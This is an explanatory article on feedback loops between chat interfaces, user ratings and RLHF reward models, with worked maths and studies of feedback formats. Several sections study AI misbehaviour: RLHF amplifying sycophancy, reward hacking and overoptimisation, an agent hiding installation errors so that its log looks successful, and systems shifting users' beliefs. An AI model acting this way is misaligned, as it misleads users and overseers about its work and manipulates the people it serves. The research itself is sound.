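# Feedback loops between interface design, user ratings and reward modelling in AI assistants

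## How chat assistants are shown, rated and retrained

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Meta AI combines a large language model, which generates text in answer to a user's message (the prompt), with an interface, through which the user sees the answer and can react to it. The interface includes the layout, speed, formatting, buttons and questions the product asks. Companies record users' reactions and use the records to train the next version of the model or to choose which version to release. Users then react to that version through the same interface, and the cycle repeats.

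The interface affects what people like and limits which reactions a company can record, so quirks of its design can end up in the model's behaviour. More generally, people do not always approve of what is good for them, so a model trained for approval may become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

The cycle centres on a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training then shifts the first model towards answers with high predicted approval. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) traces the method to work by Paul Christiano and colleagues in 2017, and its use on language models to Daniel Ziegler and colleagues in 2019. In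 an early success, OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) reported that models trained this way wrote better summaries than models ten times larger that had learned only from examples. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts how InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, extended the method to instructions in general, and how people preferred its answers to those of much larger models without such training. These projects hired people to judge the answers, and chat products later added a much larger supply of judgements from the reactions of ordinary users.

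### One answer, once round

Suppose a tenant asks an assistant whether a landlord may keep the deposit. The model generates four short paragraphs and a bulleted list, which the app displays on a phone with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down underneath. The tenant skims the list and taps thumbs-up. The company stores the conversation and the tap. The tap is a satisfaction signal, a recorded reaction that the company takes as a sign that the user liked the answer. The stored record is the same whether the tenant tapped thumbs-up because the answer was correct, because it took the tenant's side, or because the list was easy to read on a small screen.

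The fullest public account of what happens next concerns Meta's AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle that Meta ran through fifteen model versions, eight of them after the public launch in July 2024. After a release, the team filtered the logged conversations for privacy and safety, thinned out near-duplicates and balanced the rest so that at least 10% of the samples were opening exchanges and no character supplied more than 3%. Annotators judged answers from this sample, which produced preference data, a record of which answers people rated well or preferred. The team used this data to train reward models, which predict how well people would receive an answer, and then used the reward models to guide the training of a new chat model. If the new model passed offline checks,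 the team typically ran an A/B test, giving it to a random tenth of the traffic for a week and comparing those users with others who still had the old version.

Rounds of retraining can be far shorter. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, releases an improved version of its coding model Composer as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Cursor says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version of Tab, its model that suggests code as the user types, and collect the next batch of data. Developers have a reason to retrain quickly, because conversations with an old model are a poor guide to the current model's weaknesses. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and one on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, use per active user was 10.6%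 higher for the copy trained on the latest prompts.

### Signals, users and annotators

Explicit feedback is a reaction a user gives to judge a response. The company also treats some other user behaviour as a judgement, and this implicit feedback needs more interpretation.

| Signal | Kind | Usual reading | Another possible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, thumbs-down | Explicit | Good or bad answer | Agreement or disagreement with its message |
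| Heart | Explicit | Delight | A friendly way to say goodbye |
| Choice between two answers | Explicit | The chosen answer is better | It was shorter, or came first |
| Regenerating the answer | Implicit | Dissatisfaction | Curiosity about a second version |
| Copying text | Implicit | The text was useful | The user wants to check it elsewhere |
| Keeping an edit | Implicit | The edit was right | Nobody has noticed the fault yet |
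| Sending another message | Implicit | Interest | The first answer failed |
| Returning the next day | Implicit | Lasting value | Habit, or an unfinished task |

Products differ in which of these they log. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023) used 50 million partial conversations from the Chai app, with later messages, regeneration requests and star ratings attached. Nie and colleagues counted a user as continuing if another message arrived within ten minutes. Cursor tracks whether the model's edits persist in the user's code and whether the user's next message sounds dissatisfied. Researchers also use the terms differently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes training models on heart reactions at Meta and calls the heart an implicit signal, although it is explicit by the definition above.

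Paid annotators work through assigned conversations, follow written guidelines, often see two answers to the same prompt, and have to give a verdict. Users mostly see one answer, apply their own standards and give no verdict. About 0.1% of Meta AI's messages receive a heart. Han and colleagues nevertheless argue for listening to users, because annotators' guidelines encode what researchers think people want, and that assumption fails when millions of people use a product for their own purposes. Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, instead made annotators' comparisons the main reward, because user signals stayed noisy after extensive filtering, while a team can control the quality and mix of annotators' judgements.

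Hired annotators' judgements are noisy too. In a study by Nie and colleagues, three annotators compared the same pairs of answers for how engaging they were. The trained reward models matched one randomly picked annotator only 59 to 62% of the time, little better than before that training (chance would be 50%). On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the models matched them 71 to 73% of the time. I would not assume that either users or hired annotators are the better judges.

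The tenant knows why they asked the question, and an annotator has time to look up the law, but neither can tell when judging the answer whether the landlord will pay.

The two groups also overlap in practice. Meta's annotators judge conversations logged from real users, and *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models.

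### From reactions to a score

A reward model takes a conversation x and an answer y and returns a number, r(x, y). For choices between two answers to the same prompt, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which comes from a 1952 statistics paper on paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all recorded pairs, which means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The record doesn't include how strong each preference was, so choosing a response because it is slightly nicer counts the same as choosing it because the other one is dangerous.

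Only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt matter. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* that adding a constant to the score of every answer to one prompt leaves all predictions unchanged, so scores on different prompts are not comparable. Nie and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to find difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores. Longer conversations scored systematically lower, and the selection over-represented role-play and romantic prompts fourfold.

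Users give thumbs and hearts to a single answer, without comparing it with another. For these reactions, developers train a classifier that estimates P(reaction | x, y) = σ(u(x, y)), where u is the model's raw output. The loss is −[s log σ(u) + (1 − s) log(1 − σ(u))], where s is 1 if the reaction occurred and 0 if it did not. In a classifier for hearts, an answer that a user loved but did not heart is therefore labelled 0, the same as one that a user hated.

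Another weakness of single reactions is that the prompt's effect on the score doesn't cancel out, as it does when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of positive to negative reactions varied greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier trained on single reactions could predict them by recognising the kind of conversation, without assessing the answer.

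### From a score to a new model

Researchers call the assistant model being trained the policy, π, and treat it as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. The simplest way to apply a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The Chai study did this while serving users, so the chatbot's weights never changed. Han and colleagues drew four answers per prompt and used the highest-scoring one to update the policy. A larger N optimises more strongly for the reward model's score. If one answer in ten ends with a compliment, and the reward model always scores those answers highest, users see a compliment 34% of the time with N = 4 and 81% with N = 16.

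Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. Its usual objective is the average reward minus a penalty:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, π_ref, usually the model as it stood before this stage, and β sets how strongly the objective penalises that divergence. The best policy under this objective, as Chen and colleagues set out, has π(y | x) proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the reference model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a flattering one 10%, and the reward model scores the flattering answer one point higher. The best policy then gives the flattering answer 23% of the time with β = 1 and 86% of the time with β = 0.25. A related method, direct preference optimisation, substitutes the same formula into the Bradley–Terry loss and trains the policy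 on pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

The penalty limits how far the model moves from the reference, regardless of direction. It therefore holds back real improvement as much as reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. The reference can also move. Nie and colleagues used a running average of the initial and later checkpoints, and with a reference like this, many small changes can add up to a large one.

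Habits can also pass from one model version to the next without being rewarded. Nie and colleagues removed emojis from everything the reward model scored, but the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They traced the rise to the conversation histories in the training prompts, whose style the model being trained imitates. Those histories include answers from earlier models.

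### Where the interface enters

The interface acts on this process through what the user perceives, which reactions the user can express, and whom the product asks and when.

Perception covers everything that makes an answer look good before anyone checks it. Nie and colleagues filtered their annotators' comparisons by differences in length and emoji count to keep the reward model from relying on such features. Nobody can filter a live user's impression this way, though a developer can discard the record afterwards.

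The feedback users can give depends on the buttons the interface provides. A user who has only thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons cannot record that an answer was pleasant but doubtful. If leaving a heart requires a long press on the message, only people who know about the long press will leave one.

When users give ratings affects what those ratings reward, even if the buttons stay the same. Users of Meta's AI characters often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but gave one to the final concrete answer, so models trained to predict thumbs-ups favoured verbose answers over clarifying questions. Thumbs-ups also clustered at the end of conversations, among thanks and good-nights, where flattery is common. Asking for ratings only at the end would presumably strengthen these biases, and it would miss users who had already left.

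### Direct and indirect routes

User reactions can be used directly in training, either to train a reward model or as a reward themselves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that included a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Side-by-side choices can also be used directly. According to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by the blogger ziyunli in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, OpenAI trained GPT-4o on head-to-head comparisons that ChatGPT showed millions of times a day.

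On the indirect route, developers use reactions to choose which finished model to release. Before a release, OpenAI runs a small A/B test and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. This can shape behaviour even if no reactions enter the training data, because picking the best-liked of several candidates is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models. Reactions can also influence the choice of training method. Nie and colleagues switched to a different reinforcement-learning algorithm after it yielded better engagement in an A/B test. The routes can also be combined. Han and colleagues propose using their heart-prediction model to screen new candidates before release, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

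Public rankings may work in a similar way, though the evidence is weaker. LMArena ranks models by having visitors vote between their answers. Invezz (2025) reported that Google's Gemini 3 had topped that ranking shortly before OpenAI declared an internal "code red" to improve ChatGPT. The timing is consistent with OpenAI responding to Google's success, but it does not show that a ranking has decided any release.

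User approval competes with other sources of reward on both routes. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and conformity with its Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour, alongside whether users like the answers. Chen and colleagues list both RLHF and verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks of results such as mathematical solutions, as standard training methods. Some developers also use other language models as judges, which is cheap at scale but can pass on the judges' biases. How much approval shapes a model depends on its weight relative to these other sources. Tests can check a program regardless of the answer's tone, but casual conversation and personal advice offer far less to check, so fewer other rewards compete with approval there.

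## Formal models of training on user approval

A formal model replaces the assistant and its users with a few equations. It shows which results follow from which assumptions, but not how large an effect is in a real product. For training on approval, a convenient start is to split a user's rating of an answer y to a prompt x into three parts:

rating(x, y) = b(x, y) + p(x, y) + noise

The term b is the benefit to the user, and p is the effect of presentation, which includes everything that makes an answer seem better or worse than it is, such as its layout, its confident tone or when the app asks for a rating. The noise is random variation between occasions. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution and a user picks whichever of two answers has the higher total, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with r = b + p.

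With enough ratings, the noise averages out and the reward model recovers b + p, up to a constant for each prompt, but more ratings never separate b from p. Suppose answer A wins 73% of votes against answer B, a lead of one point in b + p. The votes would be the same whether A is one point more useful than B and looks no better, or is one point less useful and looks two points better.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) points out that a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, so a reward model may credit any feature that tends to appear in the preferred answers. It proposes asking people for a short reason with each choice. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) recommends that developers deliberately vary the factors they suspect of influencing preferences, instead of relying on the data users happen to produce.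 For example, a company could show the same text as a list to some users and as paragraphs to others. Any difference in ratings would come from layout, though part of it might reflect a real benefit, since a list can be easier to use. The test would also miss any feature that nobody thought to vary.

### From a narrow preference to a habit

In an example with invented numbers, a model writes in two equally useful styles, each half the time, and users prefer one of them in 54% of votes (p = 0.54). The log-odds are ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.16, so an accurate reward model scores that style 0.16 points higher. The best policy under the KL penalty reweights the reference model's answers by exp(r/β), so training to this optimum multiplies the odds of the preferred style by exp(0.16/β).

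| Penalty strength β | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers in the preferred style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 54% |
| 0.1 | about 5 | about 83% |
| 0.05 | about 25 | about 96% |

When β = 1, each style's share of the model's output matches its share of the vote, but under a weaker penalty the more popular style's share of the output exceeds its share of the vote, even though the reward model is accurate and users gain nothing. Differences between answers that are unrelated to style do not dilute this effect, because the exponential of a sum is a product and their factors cancel out. The percentages describe the optimum, and a run that stops early will usually end up closer to half.

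Best-of-N sampling behaves differently because it uses only the ranking of the scores. If the answers differ only in style, best-of-4 returns the preferred style 94% of the time, whether that style wins 54% or 90% of votes. If the answers also vary in other respects, with a standard deviation of one point, even best-of-16 returns the preferred style only about 57% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a general condition for this kind of growth. Let g be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour and 0 if it does not. At the optimum, the frequency of the behaviour changes by

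Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / E[exp(r/β)]

with both terms computed over the reference model's answers. Training therefore increases a behaviour exactly when it goes together with high exponentiated reward in what the model already produces. For weak optimisation the change is roughly q(1 − q) · gap / β, where q is the initial frequency and the gap is the difference in average reward between answers with and without the behaviour. In the style example with β = 1, this gives 0.5 · 0.5 · 0.16 = 0.04, the four percentage points between 50% and 54%. The factor q(1 − q) also means that a model which almost never shows a behaviour gives training little to amplify.

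For sycophancy, g marks agreement with a false belief that the user's prompt conveys. Comparing average scores can mislead when optimisation is strong, because exp(r/β) gives great weight to rare, very high scores. Suppose, again as an illustration, that every correcting answer scores 0.5, while agreeing answers score 0 except for one in twenty that scores 4. Agreeing answers then score worse on average (0.2 against 0.5). Starting from an even split, training with a strong penalty of β = 10 lowers agreement slightly, to 49%, but training with β = 1 raises it to 69%. A developer who checked for sycophancy only after mild training would miss the increase that stronger training causes.

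The gap in turn comes from the raters. Shapira and colleagues take every pair of answers in which one agrees with the user and the other corrects them, and average the log-odds that people choose the agreeing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model fits, the average reward favours agreement exactly when this number is positive. A majority of votes is not enough, because a few errors that nearly everyone rejects can outweigh many mild preferences for flattery. For example, if agreement wins 60% of votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% in the tenth, it wins 54% overall, yet the average log-odds are −0.09 and the reward favours correction. Collecting prompts from both sides of a dispute does not cancel the bias, because people on each side can prefer to hear that they are right.

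The same study measured how often reward models favour agreement with the user. It took factual questions, added a wrong suggestion or a challenge from the user, and had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on about 30 to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. This is good evidence for the predicted direction. The 30 to 40% figure is a weaker guide to ordinary use, because the researchers got the answers by instructing a model to agree or to correct, and because the reward favoured the truth on most prompts.

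Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings by the prompt's own author will produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent annotators. A rater who shares a misconception will tend to prefer answers that confirm it, and the person most likely to share the misconception in a prompt is the one who wrote it. They did not test this, but it is directly relevant to chat products, where thumbs and hearts always come from the author of the prompt.

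They also work out the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer. In the style example, the equivalent penalty would be 0.16 points, whatever the value of β. Such a penalty would leave the initial level of the behaviour unchanged. It also requires a detector that recognises agreement reliably even as the policy is optimised against it, and polite framing and selective emphasis make agreement hard to detect.

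### Which answers attract a reaction

Users are more likely to give a heart or thumb to some answers than to others, whereas the examples so far gave every answer the same chance of being rated. In another example with invented numbers, warm closing messages make up 5% of answers and receive a heart 1% of the time, while all other answers receive one 0.05% of the time. Out of 100,000 answers, the 5,000 closing messages receive 50 hearts and the other 95,000 answers receive about 47, so the closing messages supply about 51% of the hearts. The overall rate is about 0.1%, close to the real rate on Meta AI.

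If a developer fine-tuned a model only on answers that received hearts, half the training set would be goodbyes. Training a classifier to predict hearts and using its raw output as the reward would not remove the problem. That output would be about three points higher for goodbyes, which with β = 1 would raise them from 5% to just over half of all answers.

Those hearts may have little to do with warmth, because people who have had a good conversation may tap a heart on whatever message comes last. In that case p depends on when the message comes rather than how it is worded, and a model that says goodbye more often will not get more hearts. Comparing two possible replies at the same point in a conversation would remove the effect of timing.

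### When the reward model is wrong about approval

The examples above assume that the reward model has learned b + p perfectly. In practice it learns from limited data, and its errors matter more as optimisation gets stronger. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of this effect. Because human labels were too expensive, they replaced the human rater with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels, then optimised policies against these smaller models while tracking the gold model's score.

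The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

- d(a − c·d) for best-of-N sampling
- d(a − c·log d) for reinforcement learning

where a and c are constants that depend on the reward model. The curve for best-of-N peaks at d = a/(2c), and more optimisation beyond that point does harm. The researchers chose this form using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. In their set-up the KL penalty worked like stopping early: it halted training sooner along the same curve without improving the curve.

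Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the training data. If longer answers were better throughout the data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. A related failure occurs when a feature accompanies good ratings without causing them, as with the goodbye messages. Noise alone does not explain the decline, because if a reward model's score were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, picking high scores would still bring gains, though smaller ones than expected.

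Methods without a separate reward model are also prone to overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation and related methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in quality and may have worsened it.

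More preference data helps, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove in a simplified model that the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. On this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain the data allows by only about 41%. Letting the policy move further than the data supports brings no gain and risks overoptimisation. In their experiments, which used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, √log M fitted the best scores closely. For the smallest reward models, log M fitted about as well, so the evidence is stronger for slow growth than for the exact formula.

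Fresh data helps too, because it covers the latest policy's answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the cycle of labelling, reward modelling and training four times. Reward models became more robust from round to round, especially when trained on all the data collected so far. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Starting each round from the original policy was safest, since policies that continued from an overoptimised predecessor often failed to recover.

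These experiments with a gold reward model all treat its score as the truth, which in the split above is b + p. More and fresher labels bring the reward model closer to b + p, but they don't reduce the gap between b + p and b. Gao and colleagues give as their main limitation that the set-up cannot capture cases where raters choose what only appears to match their intent. A company could stop optimising well before the peak of the curve, lose no approval to overoptimisation, and still train its assistant towards presentation.

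### Rating what seems to have happened

An answer can also look better than it is because the user cannot see how the assistant produced it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this case and gives the example of ChatGPT users, who rate answers thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages the model has read. In the paper's formal model, the rater observes part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and rates the result expected under that belief. Standard RLHF then maximises apparent performance. The effect p is the difference between apparent and actual performance.

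Their main example is an agent that installs software and leaves a log for the user to judge. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages. When the log has no message about a package, the user cannot tell whether the agent skipped it or tried to install it, failed and hid the error. If the user thinks a hidden failure is unlikely enough, training favours suppressing errors. In a second example, successful installations leave no message by default. A user who doubts that a missing message means success will rate a long, detailed log more highly, even though they would prefer not to read one, so training favours the detailed log.

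Lang and colleagues compare a policy that is best for apparent but not actual performance with one that is best for actual but not apparent performance. They prove that the first must show at least one of two faults, provided that what the rater observes is fully determined by what happened. Raters may overestimate it more, which the paper calls deceptive inflation, or it may perform worse in reality while raters underestimate it less, which the paper calls overjustification. Neither definition requires the system to intend these effects.

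A developer who knows exactly what raters believe about the things they do not see can sometimes recover the true objective from their comparisons, but in other cases even unlimited comparisons are not enough. In the software example, suppressing errors changes nothing visible when an installation succeeds, so the developer cannot tell from the choices how the user values that success with and without the suppression. In four small tests, taking the rater's beliefs into account led to the best policy three times, though the researchers attribute one of those results to luck. The tests were toy problems with known beliefs, whereas a company does not know what each of its users assumes about a silent log or an unseen web page.

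The gap between apparent and actual performance disappears if the rater knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly from that knowledge. These conditions are unrealistic, but they suggest how experience could help. Users will stop rewarding logs that show no errors once they have learned that such logs sometimes hide a failure.

### When training changes the users

The models described so far treat users as fixed. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies auto-induced distributional shift, in which a system changes the data it later receives. A news recommender's accuracy can rise because it gets better at predicting clicks, because users who are hard to predict leave, or because the remaining users' interests become easier to predict. The accuracy figure does not show which of these happened.

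Whether a system learns to exploit such shifts depends on the training procedure as well as the goal. In one test, an agent could give up half a point now to gain a full point in the next round. Ordinary training for immediate reward taught it not to make this trade, as the designers intended. The researchers then added an outer loop, which trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. The agents now often made the trade, although the reward was the same, because selection favoured agents that were benefiting from their own earlier choices.

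In a toy news recommender, the outer loop improved accuracy but made users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and typically ended with a single type of user. The drift was built into the simulation, so the finding concerns only how much selection adds to it. Moving agents between copies of the environment, so that none benefited from its own investments, worked in the simple tests but not in the recommender.

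Companies that use A/B tests to choose between trained models run an outer loop of this kind. Each model may have been trained only to maximise the immediate rating of each answer. If the company then keeps the version with the most use after a week, it also selects for any effect the version had on its users during that week. The strength of this selection depends on how many versions compete and how much they differ, which the toy model cannot determine.

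*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what a system should optimise when its actions change what a person wants. In one example, an assistant can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob at first rates this at −100, but exposure turns him into a believer, and he then rates further exposure at +100. Over three steps his ratings total +100, so a system that maximises the sum of his ratings at each step will convert him. If Bob rates only at the end, converting him earns a positive rating even in a single step, because he gives it after he has changed. Carroll and colleagues see standard RLHF as similar to this second case, because people judge answers after reading them.

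Using Bob's original wishes throughout avoids converting him, but the assistant then keeps following whatever he wanted when the ratings were collected, including wishes he would have outgrown. If Bob has already been converted, retraining on new ratings may not undo it, because he now asks for more of the same. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either permits influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. The examples are deliberately simple and prove only that such failures can occur.

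### When the loop corrects itself and when it does not

A feedback loop corrects itself if harm lowers later ratings. If a tenant gives a thumbs-up to bad advice about a deposit, that rating will be corrected only if the tenant discovers that the advice was wrong, traces the loss to the assistant, still uses it, and can give feedback that reaches the next round of training. Bad code that fails within minutes often meets these conditions, but legal or personal advice that fails months later usually does not.

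Optimising over a longer horizon can prevent some harms and encourage others. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender whose clickbait wins clicks today but erodes trust later. A system that optimises only the next click keeps choosing clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. In Bob's case, however, a longer horizon makes converting him worthwhile. Replacing thumbs ratings with a measure such as return visits therefore helps with harms that users come to resent, but may make matters worse where the product changes what users like.

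Repeated training can also turn users' mild preference into a strong tendency in the model unless something counteracts it. In the style example, ten rounds with β = 1, each using the previous model as its reference, have the same effect as one round with β = 0.1, raising the preferred style's share to 83%. If users tire of the style as it spreads and stop preferring it once it fills 70% of answers, its share settles at 70%. If they get used to it, plain answers start to seem curt and the preference grows.

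Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, model mathematically how users adapt to a model's outputs. In each round, users pick their favourite outputs, the next model learns from these picks, and users' tastes move towards what the new model produces. When the picks are the only training data, any possible output can become permanently dominant, with users' tastes fixed on it. Which output dominates depends on where the process starts, not on whether it benefits anyone. The proof of this lock-in applies only when an output already makes up more than three quarters of the total and users' tastes are close to it, so it does not show that a small lead becomes permanent. If enough data from a fixed outside source is mixed in, the process reaches the same end point from any start, but whether that end point is good depends on the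 outside data.

Merely retraining a model on its own outputs seems less dangerous. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) reports that one form of repeated fine-tuning rarely strengthened a model's traits. It singles out repeated preference optimisation as a plausible way for traits to grow, because users may favour warmth or flattery and their tastes may drift towards what models already do. It also notes that users may stop preferring a trait once it becomes extreme, which could limit its growth.

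Approval ratings can hide harm when dissatisfied users leave. Suppose 100 people rate a new version of an assistant, which pleases 60 of them and annoys 40. If half of the annoyed users leave, 60 of the remaining 80 approve, so the approval rate rises from 60% to 75% although the assistant has not changed. The next reward model learns mainly from the users who stayed. An A/B test can catch this if the company counts everyone it assigned to each version, including those who stopped using the assistant. One of Meta's tests measured use per active user, which leaves those people out.

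## Experiments on how feedback is asked for

The question a product asks its users is also part of presentation, the term p in the formal models. Researchers can isolate the question's effect by keeping the answers the same and changing only how people respond to them, for example by replacing a score with a choice or adding a button for ties. If the recorded preferences then change by more than chance would explain, the answers cannot be the cause.

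### Scores and choices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared two common formats for collecting feedback, using 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored answers one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and either chose one or marked them equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements on each item, then converted the scores into choices, so an answer with a 5 beat one with a 4, and two 5s made a tie. The formats counted as agreeing on a pair only if both gave the same verdict (first answer, second answer or equal).

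| | Choice: equal | Choice: answer 1 | Choice: answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores: equal | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Scores: answer 1 higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Scores: answer 2 higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The matching cells add up to 40.6%, so the formats disagreed on 59.4% of pairs. (The paper's introduction gives 58% for people, but it swaps the human figure with the one for GPT-3.5, which did the same tasks.) This total overstates the conflict, because in 45% of pairs one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The formats picked opposite winners in only 14.2% of pairs, and when both picked a winner, they agreed about two-thirds of the time.

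Some of the disagreement is also noise. The study did not directly measure how often two groups using the same format would disagree. The nearest figure is that a fourth annotator's choices agreed with the combined verdict of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting a tie called by only one side as half an agreement. By the same rule, scores and choices agree about 63% of the time, so changing the format made roughly as much difference as changing the person. This comparison slightly understates the effect of format, because a verdict that pools three people should be steadier than one person's.

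Choices matched scores least often when the scores were close. Among pairs with different scores, the average gap was 1.58 points when the choice agreed with the scores, and about 1.3 points when the choice went the other way or was a tie. The scale also contributed to the ties, because raters scored about 80% of answers above 4, many of them at 7, which left little room to separate two good answers.

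People may also look for different things when they compare two answers than when they score one on its own. One task was to write a fill-in-the-blank question under strict rules about length and form, and both answers broke the rules. Two of the three people who compared the answers chose the livelier one, and one of them called the other answer boring in comparison. People who scored the livelier answer on its own checked it against the rules and gave it 2 out of 7, while the other answer got 4. A single example proves little, though, and the paper's abstract describes the opposite tendency, with people favouring dense answers when scoring and accurate ones when comparing.

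Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the feedback format affects how a trained system is evaluated. They trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers, and had people judge the results against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people judged by choosing, plain Alpaca won 33.9% of comparisons. Alpaca with the score-trained reward model won 39.2%, a lead of 5.3 points over plain Alpaca, and with the choice-trained one it won 45.1%, a lead of 11.2 points. When people judged by scoring, the leads were 5 and 4.3 points, so training on choices no longer had an advantage.

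With 553 prompts, each win rate has a margin of error of up to about four points, so the small reversal under scoring could be due to chance. The general pattern has more support because it recurred with a different kind of reward model, and again when the researchers converted the scores to choices before training, although GPT-3.5 was the judge in those repeats. Both reward models had also learned from GPT-3.5's feedback, because human labels cost too much at that scale. The experiment therefore shows that people's judgement of a finished system can depend on the format of the question, but not how much assistants trained on human scores would differ from those trained on human choices.

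Given this result, a company that trains on side-by-side choices and also uses them to decide on releases may see part of its measured progress disappear as soon as it asks users for feedback in another way.

### Ranking several answers at once

A choice between two answers doesn't show how much better the rater found the preferred one, and a score depends on a personal standard that can drift. In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, written in 2022 and released in 2026, Ou, Mayer and colleagues looked for a format that avoids both problems. Their 360 participants worked on either summaries of news articles or the colours of photos, with 30 people for each combination of task and interface.

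The six interfaces were a slider for one result, a choice between two results, sliders for several results, and three kinds of ranking. The first ranking was strict, the second allowed ties, and the third allowed ties and also recorded how far apart the results were. In the third, participants placed each result in a box on a scale from terrible to excellent, and the number of empty boxes between two results showed the distance between them. All six interfaces included an "I don't know" option. After each response, an optimiser proposed new results, until the participant was satisfied or had completed 20 rounds.

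Under this design, the results on screen changed, whereas they stayed the same in the crowdworkers' comparison of scores and choices. The slider interfaces also used a different optimiser from the others. The study therefore compares whole feedback systems, and some of the differences may come from the software rather than from how the question was asked.

The single slider required the most effort. Participants took longer per item with it than with a choice between two or with several sliders, and they needed more rounds. Ranking several summaries took longer per round than choosing between two, but no longer per summary. In the text task, participants who had to rank strictly answered "I don't know" about six times as often as those who could mark ties. The difference in the photo task was smaller and could be due to chance. People who can't mark ties seem to use other answers to express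 indifference, and a company that treats "I don't know" as missing data will misread them.

Ranking with distances should yield more information per question. A ranking of four answers gives the order of six pairs, and the distances show how strong each preference is. The labels on the boxes make rounds comparable, so the best of a poor batch does not look as good as the best of a strong one. Ou and colleagues report that this format beat all the others in both tasks, whether measured by participants' own ratings or by the preferences the optimiser inferred, but their statistics support this only for photos.

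| Ranking with distances, compared with | Text summaries | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| One slider | Better | Better |
| Several sliders | No clear difference | Better |
| Choice between two | Worse | Better |
| Strict ranking | No clear difference | Better |
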